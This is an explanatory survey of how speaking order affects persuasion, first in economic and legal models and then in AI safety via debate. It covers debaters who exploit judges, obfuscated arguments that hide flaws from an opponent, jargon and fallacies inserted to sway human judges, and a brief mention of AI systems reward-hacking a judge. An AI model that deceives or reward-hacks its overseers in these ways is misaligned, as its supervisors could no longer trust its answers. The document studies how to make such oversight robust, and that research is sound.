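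The political evidence doesn't settle how much distrust contributes, since all three explanations predict that opinions on different issues will line up. Spector's explanation also requires two fairly uniform camps, because people in a varied population would have more speakers to compare. *Voter Ideology*, a study of voters who start out unsure which policies suit them, calls the evidence that opinions line up strong, but calls the evidence that voters cluster at two separate points on the line more speculative.

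## When speaking in turn helps the simpler case or reveals less

In the town that debated its health and school budgets, the order in which people reported made no difference. In the five-aspect debate, taking turns ranked above both a single speaker and simultaneous arguments, but that ranking depends on assumptions about the evidence and the listener's time. In other models, taking turns favours whichever case is quicker to explain, or leaves the listener knowing less.

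### Bidding for the listener's attention

Levy and Razin (2010), in *When do simple policies win?*, model a debate in which the two sides bid for the listener's attention, much as rival campaigns pay for advertising. Attention comes in slots, and each slot goes to the higher bidder, but the loser also pays his bid (an *all-pay auction*). A simple case needs fewer slots than a complex one.

Blanchenay works through a version with two slots. Suppose the supporters of a bridge need only one slot, to explain that it will shorten the journey to work. The opponents need both, to explain how the loan works and then what it will do to taxes. The simple side wins if it gets either slot, and the complex side wins only if it gets both. Winning is worth 100,000 dollars to each side, and the smallest allowed bid is tiny.

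Suppose the slots are auctioned in turn, and everyone sees who won the first before bidding on the second. If the complex side won the first slot, the second would decide the outcome, and both sides would be willing to pay up to 100,000 dollars for it. In equilibrium, each would bid a random amount between zero and 100,000 dollars. Each would win half the time and pay 50,000 dollars on average, so neither would expect to gain anything. Winning the first slot is therefore worth nothing to the complex side, so it never bids. The simple side makes the smallest allowed bid and wins for certain.

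If both sides bid on both slots at once, the simple side bids on only one slot, chosen by coin toss, and bids a random amount up to 50,000 dollars. The complex side has to bid on both. Half of the time it bids almost nothing and loses. Otherwise it bids the same amount, up to 50,000, on each slot and wins half of those contests. The simple side therefore wins with probability 3/4. Each side spends 25,000 dollars on average, whereas in the sequential debate they spend almost nothing.

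The difference comes from the feedback after the first slot. A simple side that has just lost the first slot knows that everything depends on the second, and will bid up to 100,000 for it. When it bids on both slots at once, it lacks this feedback and never bids more than 50,000. If the slots came up one after the other but nobody learned who won the first, the bidding would be the same as in the simultaneous debate. Blanchenay describes the sequential debate as a way for the complex side to commit to staying out of a bidding war.

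The simple side's certain win also depends on the assumption that each side would rather see the other's policy adopted than neither. The complex side therefore has no reason to buy a slot just to keep the simple side out. If each side instead preferred no policy to its rival's, the complex side would bid for the second slot to block the simple side. It would sometimes win, and the listener might then adopt neither policy.

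This model doesn't directly show which procedure is better for the listener, because neither policy in it is correct. But a correct answer is easy to add, since the bids depend on how many slots each case needs and not on which case is right. If the complex case is right 80 per cent of the time, the listener decides correctly 20 per cent of the time in the sequential debate and 35 per cent in the simultaneous one. If it is right 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 80 and 65 per cent. If each case is right half the time, both procedures do no better than a coin toss. Taking turns therefore helps the listener only if the simpler case is usually right.

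### When there is enough attention for both cases

The listener needs at least three slots to understand both cases. With three, the result depends on how often she chooses the complex policy once she has understood both.

If the listener always prefers the complex policy once she has heard it, the two sides are evenly matched with three slots, because whichever side gets two of them wins. With four slots, the advantage passes to the complex side, which still needs only two, while the simple side needs three to stop it. If the listener only sometimes prefers the complex policy, the simple side keeps its advantage with three slots. *When do simple policies win?* (2011), the published version, finds that this advantage shrinks only when there are fairly many slots and complex policies strongly persuade the listener once she has heard them.

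When there are more than three slots and the listener is likely enough to prefer the complex policy, the effect of taking turns also reverses. The complex side wins more often than the simple side under both procedures, and it wins more often in the sequential debate than in the simultaneous one.

The reason is that the sequential debate always ends with the listener understanding both cases, so the complex side's chance of winning is just her chance of preferring its policy. In the simultaneous debate, the complex side sometimes fails to get its two slots, so its chance of winning stays below some ceiling. If the ceiling were 90 per cent and the listener preferred the complex policy 95 per cent of the time, the complex side would do better in turn. (Blanchenay's slides attach the ceiling to the sequential debate, but the argument works only if it belongs to the simultaneous one.)

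Feedback hurts the complex side when there are few slots and helps it when there are many. Blanchenay also asks whether it makes sense to auction the right to speak. A simple case has a natural advantage even without an auction. A simultaneous auction might reduce that advantage, but only by making both sides spend more.

### Speakers who design the evidence

Unlike Levy and Razin's debaters, who compete for time, the speakers in Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion* (2021) have no time limit and decide what evidence will exist. Nobody knows the facts at the start. Each speaker chooses a study, which may reveal anything from nothing to the whole truth, and can't hide or falsify the result. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*.

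Li and Norman's example is the lawsuit in which Students for Fair Admissions accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian-American applicants. Each side hired an economist to analyse the same admissions data. The economists chose different statistical models, reached very different conclusions, and then rebutted each other's reports in turn.

Li and Norman find that taking turns can't lead to a more informative outcome than simultaneous choices, and may lead to a less informative one. A simplified version of their two-state example shows why. Suppose that there is an 80 per cent chance that a new bridge will attract heavy traffic, and that otherwise the traffic will be light. The listener can build a full bridge, a small one or none:

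| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full bridge | gains 2 million | loses 3 million |
| Small bridge | gains 1 million | loses 1 million |
| No bridge | 0 | 0 |

The listener builds the full bridge if the chance of heavy traffic is at least two-thirds, the small one if it is between a half and two-thirds, and nothing if it is below a half. A contractor cares only about whether the full bridge is built. An architect likes the small bridge best, values the full bridge half as much, and places no value on having no bridge.

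Suppose the architect chooses his study first and the contractor second. If neither commissions a study, the listener builds the full bridge. The architect would like a study that takes the listener's estimate to either 60 or 100 per cent, with equal chances, because she would then build the small bridge half of the time. But whenever the estimate came out at 60, the contractor would add a study that raised it to two-thirds nine times out of ten and showed that traffic would be light the rest of the time. The architect would never get his small bridge, and would sometimes get no bridge at all. He therefore commissions nothing, and neither does the contractor. The listener builds the full bridge without learning anything, and gains 1 million on average.

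If the contractor goes first, he has to allow for the architect's study. If the listener were left 80 per cent sure of heavy traffic, the architect would design a study that led to a small bridge almost 60 per cent of the time. The architect would do something similar at any estimate from two-thirds to just short of certainty, so the contractor can be sure of the full bridge only if the listener is certain that traffic will be heavy. The contractor's best choice is a study that shows for certain whether traffic will be heavy or light. The listener then builds the full bridge if it will be heavy and nothing if it will be light, and gains 1.6 million on average.

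She does equally well if they choose at the same time. An estimate of 80 per cent isn't stable, because the architect would add his study and the contractor couldn't respond to it. An estimate of 60 per cent isn't stable either, because the contractor would add his. Whenever she is less than certain, one of them has a reason to tell her more, so in equilibrium she learns the truth.

The general argument is the same. With simultaneous choices, an estimate survives only if no speaker wants to refine it in any way. In a sequence, an early speaker ignores any refinement that a later speaker would undo, so more uncertainty can survive. Li and Norman note in their slides of the same title (2020) that every speaker can split the final estimates when choices are simultaneous, but only the last speaker can in a sequence. The last speaker therefore likes the sequence. In the example, the contractor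 gets his full bridge for certain if he goes last, and only 80 per cent of the time otherwise.

### How far this result reaches

With only two possible states, as in the example, the simultaneous outcome is always at least as informative as the sequential one. The proposition allows ties, although the paper's abstract describes the sequential outcome as always less informative. With three or more states, the two procedures may reveal different things, and neither is necessarily more informative overall.

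The result also relies on two technical assumptions. Each speaker must be able to tailor his study to the other's, so that it adds information exactly where the other's leaves doubt, and neither may choose his study at random. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, gave examples in which adding a speaker loses the listener information when either assumption fails. Their later paper uses these examples to show that taking turns can then be more informative. The first assumption seems hard to meet in practice. Two economists with the same admissions data might manage it, but two laboratories running separate experiments probably couldn't.

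Another limit matters more for the kind of debate that Glazer and Rubinstein study. Li and Norman show that the listener always learns everything if, at every estimate that would leave her undecided, some speaker would rather she knew the truth. Two debaters who want opposite answers to a yes-or-no question meet this condition. When she is exactly undecided, she has to choose one side, and the debater on the other side would rather she learned the truth, since it might change her decision. She therefore learns everything, whether they choose their studies at the same time or in turn, and whoever goes first. The architect and the contractor were content to leave her ignorant only because their interests partly overlapped, since both preferred a full bridge to none.

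Li and Norman also find that letting the speakers reply repeatedly mostly doesn't help. Whatever a speaker could reveal in an early turn, he can also reveal in his last one, so the earlier turns don't change which estimates can survive. The one exception is the opening turn, because whoever moves first can choose among the surviving outcomes. Li and Norman acknowledge that this looks odd beside real trials and debates, where rebuttals are common. They suggest that explaining rebuttals requires either private information or a limit on how much a single argument can convey, and the five-aspect debate has both.

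Adding a speaker at the beginning of the discussion never makes the outcome less informative, but adding one at the end can. In Li and Norman's example, a speaker who is alone with the listener leaves her estimate at either 50 or 100 per cent. If another speaker will follow him, he leaves it at either 67 or 100 per cent, which tells her less.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on speakers designing the evidence. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) studies speakers who choose which existing facts to disclose, and also finds that simultaneous disclosure permits full disclosure while sequential disclosure generally doesn't. If everyone else is disclosing everything at the same moment, one speaker's silence changes nothing, so he may as well disclose too. An early speaker in a sequence can hope that his silence will lead later speakers to keep quiet as well. But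 the result is a rather weak reason to expect full disclosure when disclosure is simultaneous. Hu and Sobel argue that when there are several equilibria, the fully revealing one is not the most plausible, because it relies on strategies that careful speakers would rule out.

### Who should present first in a trial

In common law trials, the prosecution or plaintiff presents evidence first and the defendant second. Lawyers usually justify this order by the presumption of innocence, but that justification doesn't show whether the order helps the defendant or makes verdicts more accurate. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021) examine both questions in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*. In their model, both sides know which witnesses are available, either side may call any of them, and no witness can lie. The side that presents first has to call someone, but the other side may pass. The listener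 (the judge or jury) knows neither the facts nor which witnesses were available.

If some witness can always prove guilt or innocence directly, the order makes no difference, because whichever side the truth favours will call that witness. The order can matter when proof is sometimes missing. D'Agostino and Seidmann give an example with four possible situations, to which one can add names and numbers:

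| Situation | Chance | Available witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 10% | neighbour |
| Innocent | 30% | neighbour and shopkeeper |
| Innocent | 30% | shopkeeper |
| Guilty | 30% | neighbour, shopkeeper and an eyewitness who proves guilt |

The listener convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is above 60 per cent.

Suppose the defendant presents first, and the listener convicts whenever she hears only the neighbour. A guilty defendant calls only the neighbour. He can't do better by adding the shopkeeper, because the prosecutor would answer with the eyewitness. The prosecutor doesn't need the eyewitness if the neighbour alone leads to a conviction. An innocent defendant who has only the neighbour presents the same evidence. The listener can't tell the two apart, and 30 out of every 40 defendants who present only the neighbour are guilty, so she is right to convict. She therefore convicts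 an innocent defendant in 10 per cent of all trials.

This can't happen if the prosecutor presents first. If he called only the neighbour against a guilty defendant, the defendant would add the shopkeeper and look like one of the innocent defendants who have both witnesses. The prosecutor therefore has to call the eyewitness straight away. When the listener hears only the neighbour, she knows there was no eyewitness to call and acquits, so every verdict is correct.

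Even in this example, the two orders can lead to the same verdicts. If the defendant presents first and the listener acquits on the neighbour's evidence alone, the prosecutor will call the eyewitness whenever he can, and every verdict is again correct. D'Agostino and Seidmann therefore say that someone prefers an order only if every equilibrium under it is at least as good for him as every equilibrium under the other order, and some are better. By this standard, neither side can ever prefer to present first, but both can prefer to present second. The listener can also prefer an order, but only when each side would rather go second. She prefers the usual common law order in this example, but in others she may prefer the defendant to go first.

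In Italian criminal trials, the defendant can suggest the order of speaking. D'Agostino and Seidmann find that letting a defendant choose the order after seeing the evidence is never better for him than always going second, and may be worse. It is also never better for the listener than either fixed order. Every outcome of the two fixed orders can still occur when the defendant chooses, including the one with the wrongful convictions.

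### When the two sides have different witnesses

The advantage of going second depends on the two sides sharing their witnesses, roughly as they do in civil cases where each must disclose its evidence to the other. In *The First and Last Word in Debates*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) also find examples where the sides have different witnesses and one side prefers to go first.

A side may prefer to speak first, even though the second side can adapt its reply to what it has just heard. A reply that helps in one trial can change what the listener infers in others, where the same side has different witnesses. A side might therefore do better on average if it could promise to forgo some of these replies. Going first has the same effect as such a promise, because there is nothing yet to reply to. In one example, a side prefers to go first even though it doesn't know which witness its opponent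 has.

They also found that, even with shared witnesses, a side may prefer to go first if it can call only a limited number of them. Glazer and Rubinstein assume this kind of limit, so the advice to speak last may be wrong when the listener's time is short.

D'Agostino and Seidmann give an example from the second presidential debate of 2012. Barack Obama waited until his closing remarks to bring up Mitt Romney's leaked comment about the 47 per cent of voters who pay no income tax. Romney had presumably prepared an answer but no longer had a chance to give it. But they point out that viewers may simply have remembered the last thing they heard.

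The model includes evidence but no speeches, and some courts make a party choose between offering evidence and speaking last. According to the UNC School of Government's *Who Goes Last?* (2018), the defence in a routine jury trial in North Carolina gets the final argument only if it has offered no evidence. Otherwise, the state speaks last. An innocent defendant may therefore have a good reason to call no witnesses, which makes his silence harder to interpret.

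### Listeners who don't reason perfectly

All these results assume that the listener draws the right conclusion from all she hears and all the speakers leave out. Psychologists have instead studied whether order affects people who hear the same evidence. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which 32 per cent of jurors voted to convict after hearing the evidence of guilt first and the evidence against it last, compared with 40 per cent after a balanced presentation. This suggests that the later evidence had more influence.

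An experiment like this can't test the strategic models, because neither side can change its evidence in response to the other. It shows another way going last might help the defendant. But D'Agostino and Seidmann describe the results of such experiments as mixed, and suspect that memory has less effect in real trials, where lawyers remind the jury of the evidence and jurors discuss it.

A listener's mistakes can also make order useful to a single speaker. If she updates her beliefs correctly, he never gains by presenting designed evidence in stages. Azrieli and Das (2025) find in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that he often gains if she moves only part of the way towards the correct belief. Suppose she moves half as far as she should, begins 20 per cent sure that his claim is true, and will act only if she is at least 65 per cent sure. Conclusive proof takes her to 60 per cent instead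 of 100, so one presentation is not enough. A second conclusive proof takes her to 80 per cent, which is enough for her to act.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

Glazer and Rubinstein judge procedures by counting mistakes, Li and Norman by how much the listener learns, and Levy and Razin only by who wins. As far as possible, the table shows which procedure each result implies is better for the listener.

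| Model | Assumption that matters most | Better for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Fixed evidence, one argument from each side | Taking turns |
| Levy and Razin, two slots | Sides buy scarce attention, and one case needs more of it | Taking turns if the simple case is more likely to be right, otherwise simultaneous |
| Levy and Razin, many slots | Plenty of attention, and a listener who strongly favours the complex case once she understands it | Taking turns if the complex case is more likely to be right, otherwise simultaneous |
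| Li and Norman | Speakers design evidence without limit, and their interests may overlap | Simultaneous, or no difference |
| D’Agostino and Seidmann | Fixed evidence that both sides share, with no limit on how much they present | Sometimes one particular side going first, and never simultaneous |

The limit on arguments is what gives taking turns its advantage in the five-aspect debate.

Li and Norman's model doesn't limit how much the listener can hear, yet taking turns can still do harm. An early speaker stays quiet because he fears what a later one will add, and the later one is content with his silence. This requires the two to share some interest, which opposed debaters in a yes-or-no debate don't. Levy and Razin's debaters are rivals, but taking turns still hurts one of them when attention is scarce, because his case takes longer to explain. Neither side starts with that disadvantage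 in the five-aspect debate, because every argument takes the same time and both cases need the same number of slots.

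## Turn order in AI debate

The economic models assume debaters with fixed interests and knowledge, whereas in *AI debate* researchers train the debaters. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question before a less capable listener, usually a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards the system that the listener sides with. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

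### What alternating turns contribute

Irving and colleagues use an analogy from the theory of computation to explain the value of taking turns. They replace the human listener with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater may make a statement, it can also solve the problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. If a second debater may reply, it can answer questions of the form "can Alice say something that survives every reply by Bob?", which most computer scientists believe form a larger class than NP.

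Each further change of speaker adds another level. If Alice speaks twice in a row, her second statement adds no level, because she could have said the same things in one longer statement. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the listener can settle every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

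One of their examples, counting prime numbers, also shows why order matters within a round. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She has to split her total into a count below 500,000 and a count above, and at least one count must be false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice splits that count the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the listener checks whether it is prime. If Alice's total is correct, she can give correct counts throughout, and Bob has no false count to point to.

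This works because Bob hears Alice's two figures before he chooses between them. If they had to move at the same time, Alice could toss a coin each round to decide which half to falsify. Bob would then follow the error through all 20 rounds only about once in a million tries.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of such a debate the listener has to read. In a method called *cross-examination*, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The listener reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. This takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The listener can leave almost all of Alice's computation unread, whereas she had to hear debater 1's whole list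 of claims about the bridge.

Letting the other debater start changes this number by at most one bit. But Alice's task must still come before Bob's, because Bob can't point to an error until Alice has written it down.

### An experiment with pixels

Irving and colleagues also tested a simple debate about images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, until they had revealed four or six in total. The listener was an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could lie about a pixel.

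The classifier recognised 48.2 per cent of the digits from four random pixels and 59.4 per cent from six. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won 85.2 and 88.9 per cent of the time. These averages cover both speaking orders:

| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins if the liar need not name a digit | Honest wins if the liar names its digit first |
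|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The honest debater always did better when it moved second. Irving and colleagues point out that if the first player has a winning strategy, the second player can copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest move on each turn. This reasoning depends on the listener considering only the final set of pixels. It fails for the best rule in the five-aspect debate, where the same argument can have a different effect as an opening than as a reply.

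Requiring the liar to name its digit before the debate mattered more than who moved first, and it removed most of the effect of turn order. When the judge saw six pixels, moving second helped the honest debater by 14 percentage points if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, but by only 3 if it did.

In many of the remaining successful lies, the dishonest debater claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

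There are three suggested remedies if order gives one side an advantage. The debaters could speak simultaneously, although this might make training noisier or harder. They could debate the same question twice, once in each order, although the listener would have twice as much to read. Or the disadvantaged side could get extra points, as the second player in Go gets 6.5, but the listener would then have to give scores and not just pick a winner.

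### Debaters who reveal features of the world

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey turn the pixel game into a general model that closely resembles the five-aspect debate. They call it *feature debate*, and it works as follows:

1. The world, w, is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity f(w), also between 0 and 1, which depends on the features.
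2. The debaters know the world. They name their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
3. A randomly chosen debater begins, and they take turns revealing one feature each until both have made N arguments. They can't lie about a feature.
4. The listener works out her estimate, the average of f over all the worlds that fit what she has heard, weighted by how likely she thought each world was at the start.
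5. Debater 1's score is the distance from the estimate to a₂ minus its distance to a₁. Debater 2's score is the negative of this, so each wants the estimate to be closer to his own answer.

The error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

This listener understands the features she sees but doesn't consider why the debaters chose them. Unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, she therefore learns nothing from the replies a debater doesn't make.

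The second speaker never does worse than he would by going first, because he can react to what he has heard. Speaking order therefore gives two possible final estimates, a lower one if the debater who wants a high estimate goes first and an upper one if he goes second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debaters' best answers are those between these two estimates. The largest possible error is then the distance from the truth to the farther estimate. For example, if the estimates are 0.3 and 0.7 and the truth is 0.6, the error can be as large as 0.3.

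The largest possible error is therefore at least half the gap between the two estimates. So Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still be wrong, because both orders can lead to the same bad estimate.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, and the error is zero. With one more relevant feature, the error can reach its maximum of 1. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its supports are sound. Each support is equally likely to be sound or not, and in fact all ten are sound. If each debater gets five arguments, the honest one can show that five supports are sound, while his opponent talks about something irrelevant. The listener then puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, whoever speaks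 first.

A more suspicious listener could judge the bridge correctly by asking the opponent to show one unsound support. If the opponent failed, that would prove the bridge safe, just as an unrefuted list of claims served as proof in the earlier example.

Another of their examples gives the last speaker almost complete control. In everyday terms, suppose three switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is up 1 per cent of the time, but today all three are up, so the light is on. Before the debate, the listener puts the chance that the light is on at 3 per cent. Each debater may then make one argument.

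If the honest debater speaks first, he reveals that one switch is up, and the listener's estimate jumps to 98 per cent. His opponent then reveals that a second switch is up, and the estimate drops to 1 per cent because she thinks the third is almost certainly down. If the honest debater speaks second, he can make sure that the estimate ends at 98 per cent.

A debater can also waste his opponent's time by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. For example, he may show that the bridge's engineer let her licence lapse, and his opponent must then spend a turn showing that she renewed it in time. If he raises the problem in the last turn, his opponent can't answer.

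Order makes no difference when the features are independent pieces of evidence, such as the advantages and disadvantages of a car. Each debater reveals his strongest evidence whether he goes first or second, and the listener adds it all up.

### Arguments that reveal part of a feature

Sometimes an argument can't convey a whole feature. For example, it may reveal which city someone lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature as a binary number and letting each argument reveal the feature's next digit. The first digit shows which half of the range the feature is in, the second shows which quarter, and so on.

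They then assume that the features become steadily less important. Changing the first feature from 0 to 1 can change the answer by at most L/2, changing the second by at most L/4, and so on, with smaller changes having proportionally smaller effects. An honest debater can then limit the error by concentrating on the early digits of the most important features, whatever his opponent says and whoever starts.

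The proof shows that after 1 + 2 + … + n arguments from each side, the error is at most L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. If L is 1, the error is at most 0.11 after 15 arguments each. The published theorem gives a simpler bound of L/2ᵏ, where k is √N rounded down. This bound relies on a mistake in the last step of the proof and is too low for short debates. With one argument each and L equal to 1, the bound is 0.5, but the error can be almost 0.75.

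### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the debate about primes, Bob could always tell which of Alice's figures was false. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by breaking an easy question into very hard parts. The opponent may know that one part must be wrong but not be able to tell which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. In the bridge example, debater 2 would know that one of the three listed claims was false but would have to guess which one to refute.

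Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to prevent this by changing what each debater does in turn:

1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until the listener can check the point in dispute.

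In earlier versions, Bob chose which smaller claim to challenge, so he lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Now Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, and he wins if neither of them can find one.

Suppose Alice argues that a program works because each of its 1,000 functions works, but one function has a bug that neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can find. If Bob had to name the faulty function, he would have a one in a thousand chance of being right. Instead, he can give each function a 99.9 per cent chance of working. If the functions are independent, the program then has only a 37 per cent chance of working. To defend her argument, Alice would have to show that some of Bob's figures are wrong, and she doesn't know enough to do that.

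Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob doesn't need much more computation than Alice to produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

Alice may also lose when she is right. If all 1,000 functions work, Bob's figures are each wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for her to attack successfully. She needs a *stable* argument, one that still holds if the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, she could offer many overlapping tests that together would be convincing even if Bob doubted each one. If she can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the listener will reject it. But an honest Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument for it is stable.

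The proof also requires Alice's strategy to be fixed before Bob's in training, because it constructs Bob's strategy by playing hers against itself many times. Here a debater commits to a strategy, whereas in the economic models the question was whether the listener could commit to a rule.

An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects both, so older summaries of the result may be unreliable.

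*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes another way for an honest debater with limited computing power to win, but it requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

### Experiments with AI debaters

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. In two studies from 2024, one led by Akbir Khan and the other by Zachary Kenton, debates between stronger language models did help weaker models judge more accurately. But both studies relied mainly on simultaneous turns, in which each debater sees only the previous rounds, so they provide little evidence about speaking order.

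*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly. Four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Each debater had three turns, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the listener. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings (all but o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash).

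The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured persuasiveness, not accuracy. Because the listener always read the second speaker's arguments last, it is unclear whether that speaker benefited from seeing the opponent's argument or from having the last word.

The choice of sides offers another possible explanation. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the listener, which the researchers had written to clash with the speaker's own views. The models often switched sides to suit this description. But the actual listener had instructions to be objective, and the second speaker got whichever side was left. If the listener's views were similar to the debaters' original ones, the second speaker often had the easier side to argue. The listener did have firm preferences, choosing the same side of a given question 86 per cent of the time on average in the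 sequential debates, whoever argued for it.

The format had much less effect on which model won. For example, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 per cent of the simultaneous debates and 76 per cent of the sequential ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous turns to avoid the bias that Carro and colleagues reported, so the study can't show whether human listeners have the same bias.

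In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Language models wrote the debates, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns describing the facts, making their accusations and rebutting each other. Participants earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

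However, the design can't separate the effect of speaking order from how hard each story was to solve. There were only four stories, and the order was the same every time a story appeared. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

The experiment does give evidence that an argument can be persuasive without being correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote the speeches of one side, either the true or the false one, to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an *anchor*, an early piece of information that people tend to rely on too much. These changes moved people's choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure may overstate the effect of such tricks in general, because they kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models.

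*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) varied the number of turns in an experiment on AI systems that learn from another AI system's verdicts and may find ways to win its approval without being right. In the first format, only Alice spoke. In the second, Bob replied, and in the third, Alice also answered his reply.

With a weakened listener, the three-speech format kept the verdicts most reliable during training, followed by two speeches and then one. Accuracy followed the same order. With three speeches, the weakened listener led to almost the same accuracy as the standard listener did with two. In preliminary tests, the standard listener gained nothing from the third speech, because its verdicts were already reliable with two. The extra speech gave Alice more time and the last word, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

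### Groups of models that seek agreement

Researchers also use the word "debate" for groups of AI models that read one another's answers and revise their own. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of this broader kind. In some, a separate model acts as judge, but in others the models try to agree on an answer or take a vote.

*When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker in groups of models that take turns. In the first round, one model answers a multiple-choice question alone, a second answers after seeing the first answer, and a third answers after seeing both. Each model updates its answer in later rounds.

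This doesn't conflict with the second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues found, because the models in the group aren't trying to defeat one another. The situation is closer to herding in a committee of experts, which a group can avoid by having every model answer independently first. In a debate before a listener, that would remove the second speaker's chance to reply.

Results are hard to compare even among these groups. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design choices that affect one another, including who sees which messages and how the group reaches its final answer. They find that most researchers use similar designs by convention, without systematically testing them against alternatives.

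### Which economic assumptions fail

In the five-aspect debate, debaters could show only real evidence. AI debaters can write anything, so the listener can't rely on most of what they say without a way to check it. One check may be enough if the opponent knows where to direct it. Irving and colleagues suggest a debate about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is telling the truth. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model for a similar reason. But a debate about a moral dilemma has no equivalent of the pixel to check, so its listener isn't protected in this way.

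The economic models also usually assume that the debaters know the facts. An AI debater may be wrong or unsure, so its silence may mean only that it failed to notice a flaw. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same trained model for both sides so that neither is much stronger, but a model is likely to miss many of the same flaws whichever side it argues.

In the economic models, a debater wants one particular decision whatever the facts are. AI debaters are rewarded only for winning, and in the original proposal they may choose their own answers, or even give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer. They therefore test whether the listener can recognise a lie, but not whether training would discourage the debaters from lying.

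The largest difference is that Glazer and Rubinstein's listener chooses her persuasion rule knowing how the debaters will respond to it, which is what makes replies so useful. Designers of AI debates can choose the procedure, but they can influence a listener's persuasion rule only indirectly, through instructions or training. The image classifier, for example, had learned from random pixels, so it treated the pixels that a liar had carefully selected as if they were random too. It was committed to its rule, in the sense that it followed it consistently, but nobody had designed that rule for debate.

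Training the listener on actual debates might teach it to be more suspicious. Irving and colleagues kept their classifier fixed because training it together with the debaters would have required the correct answers. AI debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors don't know.
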